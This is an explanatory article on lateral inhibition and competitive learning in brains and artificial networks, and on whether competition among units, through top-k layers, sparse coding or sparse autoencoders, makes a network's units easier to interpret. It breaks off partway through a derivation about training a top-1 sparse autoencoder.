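# What research on lateral inhibition predicts about training neural networks to be interpretable through competition

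## What is lateral inhibition, and why might it make a neural network easier to read?

Lateral inhibition occurs when active units suppress the activity of other units in the same layer. Physiologists measured it in the eye, where it sharpens edges. Brain modellers later combined it with learning, and some researchers now build versions of it into artificial neural networks, hoping to make the networks easier to interpret.

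An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody assigns a role to each unit, and after training it is often hard to tell what a unit's activity represents. If the units in a layer had to compete to be active, each might develop a distinct role, and a person could then read the network one unit at a time.

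### Contrast in the eye

The classic case of lateral inhibition is in the eye of the horseshoe crab, *Limulus*. This compound eye has many facets, and behind each sits a cluster of receptor cells with its own nerve fibre. The physiologist Haldan Keffer Hartline, who had at first thought these receptors worked independently, noticed that stray light in the laboratory often slowed a receptor's firing because it fell on the receptor's neighbours. In *Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus* (1956), Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff found that a receptor fired more slowly when the light on its neighbours was brighter or covered a larger area. Close neighbours had the strongest effect. When they cut the fibres running sideways between facets, the inhibition disappeared.

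Hartline (1967), in *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, his Nobel lecture, described the simplest version of the experiment, with two receptors. Lit alone, receptor A fired 53 times in 1.5 seconds and receptor B 46 times. Lit together, they fired 43 and 35 times. Both rates fell, but the gap between them grew from 7 to 8 and the ratio from 1.15 to 1.23, since the more active receptor inhibits the less active one more than the reverse. For any number of receptors Hartline used one equation per receptor:

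rₚ = eₚ − Σⱼ Kₚⱼ (rⱼ − r⁰ₚⱼ)

Here eₚ is the rate at which receptor p would fire without inhibition from its neighbours, and rₚ is its actual firing rate. Kₚⱼ is the strength of the inhibition from receptor j, and r⁰ₚⱼ is the firing rate below which receptor j has no effect on receptor p. The inhibition depends on the neighbours' actual firing rates, which are themselves reduced by inhibition, so the equations must be solved together.

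The same arithmetic exaggerates edges. A receptor just on the bright side of an edge has some dim neighbours, so it is inhibited less and fires faster than receptors deep in the bright area. The opposite happens just on the dark side. Hartline and his colleague Floyd Ratliff recorded from one receptor while the eye slowly scanned a gradient from light to dark. The firing rate followed the true brightness when every other receptor was masked. Without the mask, it had a peak and a dip where a human observer sees the illusory stripes known as Mach bands.

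Inhibition in this eye changes how fast a receptor fires but not which patch of the scene the receptor faces, so it gives no receptor a new specialty. To create new specialties, competition has to affect learning as well.

### Harder and softer competition

Suppose four units would have activities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 without inhibition. Let each unit inhibit all the others with the same strength K, with no threshold, and let no activity fall below zero. At K = 0.1, Hartline's equations settle at 3.59, 2.48, 1.37 and 0.26. At K = 0.2, the weakest unit's activity drops to zero. At K = 0.8, only the first unit stays active, at 4, because its inhibition of the second (0.8 × 4 = 3.2) exceeds the second's uninhibited activity of 3. Strong enough lateral inhibition thus becomes winner-take-all (WTA), competition that leaves only the most strongly driven unit active.

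Engineers usually skip the back-and-forth and compute an outcome directly. The three common operations differ in how much they leave to the losers.

| Operation | Formula for output yᵢ, given inputs x | Result for 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | xᵢ if it is the largest input, otherwise 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Top-k (here k = 2) | xᵢ if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | 4, 3, 0, 0 |
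| Softmax | exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 |

Softmax turns the inputs into positive shares that add up to one. Raising any one input lowers every other unit's share because it increases the denominator they all have in common. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, Bridle described softmax as a differentiable generalisation of winner-take-all. "Differentiable" means that the output changes smoothly with the input, which suits the usual way of training networks by many small corrections. Scaling up the inputs strengthens the competition. For example, doubling them from 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 8, 6, 4 and 2 raises the first unit's share from 0.64 to 0.86.

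In competitive learning, only or mainly the unit that wins on an input adjusts its weights to that input. Research on learning through competition goes back to the 1970s. Christoph von der Malsburg combined lateral inhibition with changing connections in a 1973 model of the visual cortex, and Stephen Grossberg developed a theory of learned pattern categories in 1976. Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map (SOM), published in 1982, places the units on a grid and lets the winner's neighbours learn too. In 1985 David Rumelhart and David Zipser presented competitive learning as a way for a network to discover features without a teacher.

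### What there is to read in a transformer

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feedforward layers, also known as multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, then work on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the standard form of an MLP layer:

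Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The weights W₁ and offsets b₁ turn the token's vector h into a much longer list of numbers. Each entry in this list is a neuron. The function σ then acts on each number; the original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ and b₂ turn the list back into a vector of the original length, which the model adds to h.

Neurons in an ordinary MLP layer do not inhibit one another, because σ acts on each entry separately. To make them compete, a designer has to replace σ with a function that acts across the layer, such as top-k, or add a penalty on activity during training. The softmax in a transformer's attention layers creates competition between positions in the text, not between neurons.

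A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French. It usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern of relative activity across neurons. The activity along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that turning the feature up or down should change the model's behaviour to match.

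The easiest network to read would have one neuron for each feature. A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives curve detectors in vision models as examples, and reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

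A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. In the smallest case, one number represents two features, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. A ReLU can read out the first feature, and a ReLU applied to the negated number can read out the second. If both features are present, they cancel, and this kind of error is called interference. If each feature is rare, the two seldom occur together, so interference adds little error on average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as two features sharing one dimension become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while the best purely linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in each.

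Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. A network with two dimensions and five features kept only the two most important features when features were present most of the time, but when features were rare, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

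Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Shi and colleagues note that two features can be at right angles to each other but not line up with the neuron axes, so that each neuron responds to both. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computation as the specially trained units of sparse autoencoders. The neurons in a sparse description may still be hard to name, but the result weakens the case for giving up on neurons as unreadable.

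### Where the competition takes place

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. An encoder turns the activations into latent values, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up one direction per active latent to reconstruct the activations. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus, in the standard version, a penalty on total latent activity. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, so the latents compete directly. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of its activations. They examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

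A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer contains many subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores, so whole blocks of neurons compete instead of single neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain that neurons for German need not run on French text, so a model can have many more neurons while using a similar amount of computation per token. They also expected MoE models to have less superposition, since neurons that are idle most of the time use so little computation that the model can dedicate them to rare features.

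An SAE is trained on a finished model and leaves that model unchanged. If its latents are muddled or incomplete, researchers have a poor description of the same network. Competition inside an MLP layer, or between experts, is part of the model's own training, so it produces a different network from the one researchers would otherwise have studied. It can make the neurons easier to read, but it can also make the model's predictions worse.

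### The hypothesis and the case against it

The hypothesis is that if units must compete, each will come to represent one feature that a person can name. One reason to expect this is that when two units respond to the same inputs, the stronger suppresses the weaker, so the weaker can contribute only by responding to something else. Another is that a feature spread over many neurons needs many of them active together, which a limit on active units prevents. Elhage and colleagues found some support for the hypothesis in the toy networks, where adding a penalty on hidden activity removed superposition but made the networks worse at their task. If each neuron represented one feature, a researcher could list everything a layer represents by going through its neurons.

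The counter-hypothesis is that superposition is useful to the network, so training will get around any pressure against it. Elhage and colleagues argue that language models have a very large number of rare features, such as facts about people mentioned less than once in a million tokens. Superposition may therefore let a model perform like a much larger one, and a layer without it would lose that capacity. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to build softmax-style competition into MLP layers. More neurons became readable, but there were signs that other features had become harder to find.

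Bricken and colleagues went further and trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This is the strictest form of winner-take-all, and it makes superposition impossible, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they use an example with a single on-off neuron and four features, A to D, which are assumed to be equally common. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token.

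Suppose the neuron fires only for A. The model then puts all its probability on the right token a quarter of the time, and otherwise splits it evenly among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty for putting too little probability on the right token, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. A polysemantic neuron that fires for both A and B lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.7, because the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens.

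The example depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, one per feature, the loss would be zero and mixing features would not help. The argument therefore applies wherever features far outnumber neurons, which is probably normal in language models. The example also depends on how the loss is calculated. Bricken and colleagues point out that under squared error, which SAEs use, a monosemantic solution can do at least as well as a polysemantic one. Competition may thus work better among the latents of an SAE than among the neurons of the model it describes.

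Between full success and full evasion there are other possibilities, and one layer can show several of them at once:

- Clean specialists. Each unit responds to one feature that a person can name, and does so whenever that feature is present.
- Dead units. Some units never win or never activate, so they get no learning signal from the main objective and their capacity goes to waste.
- Hidden or merged features. A feature that loses the competition survives as weak activity spread over other units, or shares a unit with something unrelated. Someone who looks only at the strongest responses will miss it.
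- Unstable roles. A unit's specialty drifts during training, or changes with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. A label that was right for one version of the network is then wrong for the next.
- Map structure created by the method. Some methods train neighbouring units to behave alike, as the self-organizing map does. An orderly layout may then reflect the training rule more than any order in what the network has learned.

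## When does competitive learning give each unit one clear specialty?

In the simplest form of competitive learning, a unit that wins on an input x, written as a list of numbers, changes its own list of weights w by

Δw = η(x − w)

The learning rate η is a number between 0 and 1, usually small. At η = 0.1, each win moves the winner's weights a tenth of the way toward the input. This makes the unit more likely to win on similar inputs, and after many wins its weights lie near the average of the inputs it wins.

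### The winner's rule is a form of clustering

Statisticians use almost the same procedure, k-means clustering, to sort data into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, then repeatedly assigns each data point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points. The winner's rule does this one input at a time, with the units' weights as the centres. If η is 1 on a unit's first win, 1/2 on its second, 1/3 on its third and so on, the unit's weights are always the mean of the inputs it has won. For example, a unit with a single weight that wins on 2, 4 and 9 moves to 2, then 3, then 5. With a constant η, recent inputs count for more.

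Both procedures lower the same error, the squared distance from each input to the nearest unit's weights, averaged over all inputs. *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* (Mozer, 1990) notes that when this error is as low as possible, each unit's weights are the mean of the inputs it wins. A researcher can therefore predict what the units will represent by working out which k averages would best approximate the data. Matching a concept that a person would name does not in itself lower the error.

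The equivalence holds only if the winner is the unit whose weights are nearest to the input. Many networks choose the unit with the largest weighted sum of inputs, which may not be the nearest. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and two units have weights (1, 0) and (3, 0). The first unit matches the input exactly, but the second wins because its sum is 3 and the first unit's is 1. Wells shows in *Simple Adaptive Competitive Networks* that if two units' weight vectors point in the same direction, the unit with the longer vector always wins and the other never learns. The unit with the largest sum is guaranteed to be the nearest only when all the weight vectors have the same length.

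### What Rumelhart and Zipser's units learned

Rumelhart and Zipser used input patterns of zeros and ones and made each unit's weights sum to 1. Each time a unit won, they removed a fixed proportion of each of its weights and divided the total removed equally among its weights from active inputs. This is the winner's rule with each input pattern scaled to sum to 1. When all patterns have the same number of active inputs, each weight settles in proportion to how often its input is active when the unit wins.

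Their first experiments used 16 inputs, which they drew as a 4 × 4 grid. Each pattern switched on two neighbouring inputs, giving 24 possible patterns. With two units, each came to respond to one half of the grid. The boundary usually ran horizontally or vertically, rarely diagonally, and it differed from run to run. The network had no information about the layout except which inputs came on together. With four units, three settled on compact squares and the fourth on two separate patches. That arrangement was stable, although a better one existed.

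Rumelhart and Zipser next used pairs of letters drawn in dots, and found that the units' specialties depended on how many units competed. When the pairs were AA, AB, BA and BB, and two units competed, one detected A and the other B in the same position, which was the first in some runs and the second in others. Four units learned one whole pair each. In another experiment, the first letter was A or B and the second was A, B, C or D. Two units always divided these pairs by the first letter, and four units always divided them by the second.

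In these experiments, patterns were similar to the extent that they shared dots. With the single letters A, B, S and E, two units grouped A with E and B with S, because those letters look alike in the font. Rumelhart and Zipser could change this grouping by adding a second letter. After training on AA, BA, SB and EB, one unit responded to A and B in the first position and the other to S and E, even when the second letter was missing. The letter experiments also needed an extra rule to help units that never won start winning.

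The most instructive failure came from six horizontal and six vertical lines on a 6 × 6 grid. Each of two units typically took three horizontal and three vertical lines, although a person would expect them to divide the lines by direction. Lines in the same direction share no dots, while every horizontal line shares one dot with every vertical line. The mixed division therefore has a lower clustering error. With dots valued 0 or 1, the mean squared distance from each line to its group's average is 4.5, compared with 5 when the lines are divided by direction.

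Rumelhart and Zipser had to supply a label to get units that distinguished horizontal from vertical lines. They added a second grid that showed one fixed horizontal line whenever the line in the first grid was horizontal, and one fixed vertical line whenever it was vertical. When there were only two units, they learned to respond only to the label and responded at random without it. When there were four, two shared the vertical lines and two shared the horizontal ones, and they kept these roles after the label was removed. Rumelhart and Zipser then added a layer of two units that received input from two such groups of four, and this layer produced one unit for each direction.

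### Conditions for a clean specialty

The clustering error explains these outcomes, and it also shows when each unit will end up with one specialty that a person can name.

First, the inputs need to fall into separated groups. If each unit's weights sit at the centre of one group, the boundary between two units lies halfway between their centres. An input can cross that boundary only if it is farther from its own centre than the midpoint is. When the inputs form no clear groups, small changes in the weights can move patterns from one unit to another, an instability that Grossberg analysed in 1976. The groups also have to match the distinctions the reader cares about, which the lines did not.

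The number of units should be close to the number of groups. With too few units, one unit wins on two groups and its weights settle between those groups, which makes it polysemantic. With too many, several units share one group, as happened with the two units that shared the vertical lines.

Even with the right number of units, poor starting weights can prevent each group of inputs from getting its own unit. Suppose the inputs are single numbers in three groups: −1 and 1, 9 and 11, and 19 and 21. Units with weights of 0, 10 and 20 would each cover one group, and the mean squared distance from an input to its nearest unit would be 1. But units that start at −1, 1 and 15 stay there on average, because the unit at 15 is nearest to all four larger numbers and 15 is their mean. Two units split the first group and the third covers the other two groups, so the mean squared distance is about 17.

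A further condition is that each input has only one cause. A cause is anything that contributes to an input and can vary separately from the rest, such as one line in a picture or the language of a text. Winner-take-all gives each input a single winner, so a unit's weights come to describe whole inputs. When an input combines several causes, the weights describe the combination rather than any one cause.

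### When every input carries two features

In a simple example, each input consists of two numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each number is a feature, and the four possible inputs are the corners of a square. Two units can divide the corners by the first feature, with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), or by the second, with weights (0, 1) and (0, −1). Either way, every input lies at a squared distance of 1 from the winning unit's weights. The data favour neither division, so the one the units learn depends on their starting weights.

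A worse outcome can also be stable. One unit can win on the corner (1, 1) alone while the other, with weights of (−1/3, −1/3), wins on the remaining three. The mean squared distance is then 4/3, and neither unit represents either feature.

If the first feature is ±1 and the second is ±0.5, the square becomes a rectangle. Splitting the inputs by the first feature leaves an error of 0.25, while splitting them by the second leaves an error of 1, so the best split follows the feature with the larger variance. If the first boundary runs through the centre at a random angle, about 70% of starts end with this split, and about 94% do when the first feature is ten times as large as the second. A feature that barely changes the input is therefore likely to get no unit, even if it matters a lot for a later task.

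Adding units reduces the error without separating the features. Four units can take one corner each, which eliminates the error, but each unit then represents a combination such as "first positive, second negative". To find out whether the first feature is positive, a reader has to check two units. Giving each combination of ten such features its own unit would take 1,024 units. Twenty units, one for each value of each feature, could carry the same information, but only if ten could be active at once.

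### Several pools of competitors

One way to allow this is to divide the layer into pools, each with its own winner. Rumelhart and Zipser's networks already had this option. On the square, two pools of two units could represent both features, but nothing makes the pools learn different ones. Mozer points out that if one division of the inputs is clearly the best, all the pools will tend to learn it.

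Mozer's solution, iterative competitive learning, arranges the pools in stages. After each stage it subtracts the winner's weights from the input, and the next stage receives only the remainder:

x′ = x − w(winner)

On the rectangle, the first pool learns the weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Subtracting the winner's weights from the input leaves (0, 0.5) or (0, −0.5), regardless of which side the input came from, and the second pool learns to tell these apart. Each unit represents one value of one feature, and adding the two winners' weights gives the original input.

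Mozer tested the method on an image, cut into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, using 80 stages of two units. At 0.75 bits per pixel, its signal-to-noise score was 2.15, compared with 1.75 for a network that Cottrell, Munro and Zipser had trained by backpropagation. The score measures how well the code rebuilds the image, so it doesn't show whether a person could name what each stage encoded. Errors in early stages also affect later ones. If the first pool settles into the one-corner arrangement on the square, the remainders are (0, 0), (−2/3, −2/3), (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3), which mix the two features for the second pool.

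### Inhibition that the units learn

Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, dropped the pools and let the units learn how strongly to inhibit each other. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. Földiák's inhibitory connections grew by the same principle, so units that were often active together suppressed each other more. This is called anti-Hebbian learning because the stronger inhibition reduces the joint activity that caused it.

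The network has three learning rules. In them, yᵢ is 1 if unit i is active and 0 otherwise, cᵢⱼ is the strength of inhibition between units i and j, and tᵢ is the threshold unit i must exceed to become active. The number p is the fraction of inputs on which each unit should be active, and α, β and γ are learning rates.

| What changes | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Δwᵢ = β yᵢ (x − wᵢ) | Every active unit follows the winner's rule |
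| Inhibition | Δcᵢⱼ = α (yᵢyⱼ − p²) | Units active together too often inhibit each other more |
| Threshold | Δtᵢ = γ (yᵢ − p) | A unit that is active too often becomes harder to activate |

The target is p² because two independent units that are each active with probability p are both active with probability p². Suppose p is 1/8 and two units have learned the same thing. They are active together on 1/8 of inputs, eight times the target of 1/64, so the inhibition between them grows until it suppresses one of them, which can then learn something else.

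Földiák's test used 8 × 8 pixel pictures in which each of 16 horizontal and vertical lines appeared independently with probability 1/8. About 61% of such pictures contain two or more lines. Each of the 16 units came to respond to one line, whereas strict winner-take-all would have to assign a single winner to each of 65,536 combinations. Top-k with k = 2 would also be wrong for most pictures, because only about 29% have exactly two lines, even though the average is two.

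Spratling and Johnson (2002) argue in *Pre-integration lateral inhibition enhances unsupervised learning* that the result depends on p. Two units that are active together may be duplicates that need more inhibition, or they may be responding correctly to two causes that are both present. Their activity alone does not show which. To distinguish these cases, Földiák's rule relies on the assumption that all causes are equally common and that every pair occurs together equally often.

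A wrong assumption about how often lines occur together can silence detectors whose lines are present. Suppose two lines each appear in 1/8 of pictures but occur together in 1/16, four times as often as they would by chance. The inhibition between their detectors keeps growing until both are active on only 1/64 of pictures. At least one detector then stays silent in three out of four pictures that contain both lines. The threshold rule lowers the silenced unit's threshold until the unit is active often enough again, which can also make it respond to pictures without its line.

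Spratling and Johnson moved the inhibition from the units' outputs to their inputs. In their network, an active unit with a strong weight from a pixel blocks other units from using that pixel, but not their other pixels. Two parallel lines share no pixels, so their detectors hardly affect each other. On Földiák's task, all 25 training runs produced one detector per line, most within 210 pictures. When the network had 32 units for the 16 lines, the spare units mostly stayed unused. Noise in the pictures made the method less reliable, and only 60% of runs succeeded at the highest noise level.

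They also tested one trained network on 100,000 new pictures, and it failed on 13. All 13 contained seven or eight lines, most of them in the same direction, and the units for the one or two lines that crossed them responded too weakly. Such pictures should be hard for this kind of method, because a vertical line that crosses seven horizontal ones shares seven of its eight pixels with them.

### Sparse coding

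Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), started from a goal and derived the competition from it. Each unit i has a feature φᵢ, a pattern that it can contribute to a reconstruction of the input, and an activity aᵢ that sets how much it contributes. The activities and features should together minimise

‖x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

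As in a standard sparse autoencoder, the first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. S can be, for example, the absolute value of the activity. For each image patch, the method first finds the best activities and then adjusts the features slightly to reduce the remaining error. A sparse autoencoder skips this search and computes the activities in a single step.

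Olshausen and Field trained their network on patches of natural images. The features it learned, which were not specified in advance, were small edges and bars at particular positions, angles and scales, much like the patterns that activate simple cells in the visual cortex. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined codes with more features than the input has dimensions. Features in such a code have to overlap, as they do in superposition.

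Sparse coding needs a further condition to learn the true features, because its penalty can favour combinations of them. In the two-feature example with inputs (±1, ±1), a pair of features along the axes and a pair along the diagonals both reconstruct every input perfectly. The axis pair matches the true features, but each input needs a total activity of 2. With the diagonal pair, each input needs only one active unit, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. If S is the absolute value, the penalty therefore favours the diagonal pair, which represents combinations.

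The outcome changes if each feature is often absent, with a value of 0. Suppose each is present with probability q. The axes then use an average total activity of 2q, and the diagonals use √2(2q − q²). The axes use less activity when q is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59. So in this example, sparse coding recovers the separate features only if each is absent more than about 41% of the time. Most features of text are rare, so they usually meet this condition easily.

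### Inhibition in proportion to overlap

In 2008 Christopher Rozell and colleagues published the locally competitive algorithm, which finds the activities for sparse coding with a network of units that inhibit each other. Each unit m has an internal level uₘ that changes over time:

τ duₘ/dt = φₘ·x − uₘ − Σₙ≠ₘ (φₘ·φₙ) aₙ

The constant τ sets the speed. The product φₘ·x is the unit's drive, which measures how well its feature matches the input. In the simplest version, the unit's activity aₘ is uₘ − λ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The product φₘ·φₙ measures how much two features overlap. For features of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. When the network settles, the equation has the same form as Hartline's for the horseshoe crab, with the overlap in place of his inhibition strength K.

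The overlap appears because an active unit n already contributes aₙφₙ to the reconstruction, which accounts for (φₘ·φₙ)aₙ of unit m's match with the input. Subtracting that amount leaves what unit m could still add. Mozer's method subtracts in stages, while here all the units subtract from one another at the same time.

In a small example, three units have the features (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Units 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.8, and unit 3 overlaps with neither. The input is (1, 0, 0.5), which contains feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 3 at strength 0.5. Feature 2 is absent, but unit 2 still gets a drive of 0.8 because feature 2 resembles feature 1. If we set λ to zero for simplicity, the activities settle as follows.

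| Kind of competition | Unit 1 (present, strength 1) | Unit 2 (absent) | Unit 3 (present, strength 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: drive only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Uniform inhibition, K = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Inhibition equal to overlap | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Top-k and uniform inhibition both keep the false unit and silence a real one. Changing the strength of uniform inhibition does not help. When it is weaker than K = 1, it keeps the units in the order of their drives, so it cannot silence unit 2 while unit 3 stays active. Inhibition equal to the overlap gives the correct answer. It would also do so if features 1 and 2 were both present at strength 1, because units 1 and 2 would each have a drive of 1.8, and subtracting 0.8 would bring both back to 1.

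A trained network can avoid some of this problem without changing the competition. If unit 2 learned input weights of (0, 1/0.6, 0) that differ from the feature it contributes, its drive here would be zero and top-k would choose correctly. Input weights can cancel every overlap this way only if there are no more features than dimensions. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so some false drive remains and the kind of competition still matters.

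Matching inhibition to overlap cannot separate features that always occur together. If two such features are at right angles and each always has strength 1, representing them with separate units takes a total activity of 2, while a single unit for the pair takes only 1.41. The activity penalty is therefore lower for the merged unit, and nothing in the data shows that the features are separate.

In artificial networks, inhibition matched to how much features overlap should separate causes that are sparse and sometimes occur apart, while uniform inhibition should suppress features that occur together. Softmax and top-k are uniform in this sense because they compare the sizes of the units' inputs, regardless of which features overlap. They should do little harm where only one feature matters at a time. But a single token can be French, part of a quotation and the name of a city at once. A layer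 with uniform competition should then tend to lose the weaker of these features, or use one unit for a common combination of them.

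## Do these results carry over to networks trained by backpropagation?

The networks in the previous section mostly learned without a task. Most networks today learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Together, these effects make up the gradient. Training shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

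Competitive learning combines two kinds of competition. The fast kind is between activities and determines which units are active for a given input. The slow kind is between weights and happens over many inputs, as training makes some units more likely to win and others less likely.

### Fast competition, with and without memory

Two units that excite themselves and inhibit each other show how fast competition works:

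x₁′ = −x₁ + [I₁ + s·x₁ − w·x₂]₊

x₂′ = −x₂ + [I₂ + s·x₂ − w·x₁]₊

Here x₁′ is the rate at which the activity x₁ changes, I₁ is the input to unit 1, s is the strength of self-excitation and w is the strength of inhibition. The brackets replace negative values with zero. If s is below 1, a unit on its own settles at I/(1 − s) instead of growing without limit.

While both units are active, subtracting the second equation from the first gives

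(x₁ − x₂)′ = (s + w − 1)(x₁ − x₂) + (I₁ − I₂)

If s + w is below 1, the difference between the units' activities settles and both can stay active. For example, with s = 0.2, w = 0.4 and inputs of 1 and 0.9, the activities settle at about 0.92 and 0.67. If s + w is above 1, any difference keeps growing until one unit's activity reaches zero.

Suppose unit 1 has won and settled at I₁/(1 − s). Unit 2 stays silent as long as its input is smaller than the inhibition it receives, which means

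I₂ < w·I₁/(1 − s)

With s = 0.2 and w = 1.2, the right-hand side is 1.5 × I₁, so the losing unit needs 50% more input than the winner to take over. If I₁ stays at 1, unit 2 takes over from unit 1 only when I₂ rises above 1.5. It then keeps winning until I₂ drops below about 0.67. Between these values, the winner depends on which unit won earlier.

Winner-take-all does not require this memory. Hartline's equations have no self-excitation, yet the earlier example with K = 0.8 had a single winner. This happened only because the largest input, 4, was well above the next, 3. If the second input had been 3.5, both units would have stayed active, whatever their previous activity.

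The same analysis extends to larger networks. Hahnloser, Seung and collaborators called a set of units permitted if some input can make exactly those units stably active together. *Pattern completion in symmetric threshold-linear networks* (2015) explains that the permitted sets depend only on the connections, not on the input. According to *Encoding binary neural codes in networks of threshold-linear neurons* (2012), a set is permitted if the connections among its units, together with each unit's decay, form a stable system. For the two-unit circuit, this means s + w is below 1.

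*Linear-Threshold Network Models for Describing and Analyzing Brain Dynamics* (2024) adds that in suitable networks with symmetric connections, any set that contains a forbidden set is also forbidden. If every pair is forbidden, only one unit can win, however many compete. Such a network cannot use two units to represent two features of the same input, even if both features are strong.

### Winner-take-all through a shared inhibitor

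In the brain, excitatory cells often compete through an inhibitory cell that they share. Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, analysed a circuit with one inhibitor and any number of excitatory units, whose activities range from 0 to 1. Each excitatory unit excites itself with strength v and the inhibitor with strength p. The inhibitor suppresses each of them with strength q and itself with strength r. The circuit produces a full winner under three conditions:

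- v < 1, which gives the circuit a single stable state for each set of inputs.
- p ≥ 1 + r, which lets one fully active unit drive the inhibitor to its maximum.
- The largest input is at least δ and all others are at most −δ, where δ = 1 − v + q. Inputs are relative to the midpoint between the two largest.

For example, when v = 0.8 and q = 0.5, δ is 0.7, so the largest input must exceed the next largest by at least 1.4. If the gap is smaller, several units can stay partly active. Betteti and colleagues show that stacking circuits helps. In one example, four layers produced a single winner from inputs that differed by 0.005.

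The first condition rules out the memory found in the two-unit circuit. If the inhibitor responds quickly and stays below its maximum, its activity is p(x₁ + x₂)/(1 + r). Each of two competing units then receives inhibition of c(x₁ + x₂), where c = pq/(1 + r). In the notation of the two-unit circuit, s = v − c and w = c, so s + w = v. In this range, therefore, only self-excitation above 1 can create memory. Strengthening the shared inhibition cannot, because it suppresses the winner as much as the challenger.

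Memory helps a network settle on one winner when inputs tie. In *Computational Tradeoffs in Biological Neural Networks*, Lynch, Musco and Parter (2016) studied units that fire at random and receive equal inputs. In their networks, "convergence" inhibitors suppress firing until, by chance, only one unit fires. A "stability" inhibitor then keeps the others silent, while self-excitation keeps the winner firing. With one inhibitor of each kind, the expected time to choose among n units grows no faster than log n.

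Softmax and top-k layers in a transformer compute their outputs in one step from the current scores, so a unit gets no advantage from having won on the previous token. Attention lets earlier tokens influence the scores, but another unit still wins as soon as its score is higher. Any lasting advantage for early winners in a transformer must therefore arise during training.

### Which units learn in a top-k layer

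Let unit i in a top-k layer have incoming weights wᵢ, a score zᵢ = wᵢ·x and an output yᵢ. The gradient of the loss L with respect to its weights is

∂L/∂wᵢ = gᵢ x if unit i wins, and 0 if it loses,

where gᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ measures how the loss changes as the unit's output increases. The gradient for the unit's outgoing weights contains the factor yᵢ, so that is also zero for a loser. Unless two scores are tied, a tiny change in a loser's weights does not change the winners. Backpropagation therefore gets no information about whether a loser would have done better.

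With softmax, every unit gets some gradient, but the gradient on a unit's score is multiplied by that unit's share of the output. For scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weakest unit's share is 0.03. Doubling the scores reduces it to 0.002, so stronger competition leaves the weakest units with almost no gradient.

Top-k training, like competitive learning, thus updates only the winners. Competitive learning always moves the winner's weights toward the input, whereas backpropagation changes them by −ηgᵢx. This changes the winner's score on the same input by −ηgᵢ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score rises if more activity from the unit would lower the loss, since gᵢ is then negative. It falls if more activity would raise the loss, and another unit may then win next time.

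### Oja's rule in a top-1 autoencoder

The match with classical learning is closest in a simple sparse autoencoder with one winner per input. Let each latent have a direction d of length 1, which serves as both its encoder and its decoder weights. The latent with the largest score a = d·x wins, and the reconstruction is a·d. The loss is

L = ½‖x − a·d‖²

Because a also depends on d, there are two contributions to the gradient. The decoder contributes −a(x − a·d). The encoder contributes −(d·(x − a·d))x, which is zero because d·x = a and d has length 1. One step of training therefore changes the winner by

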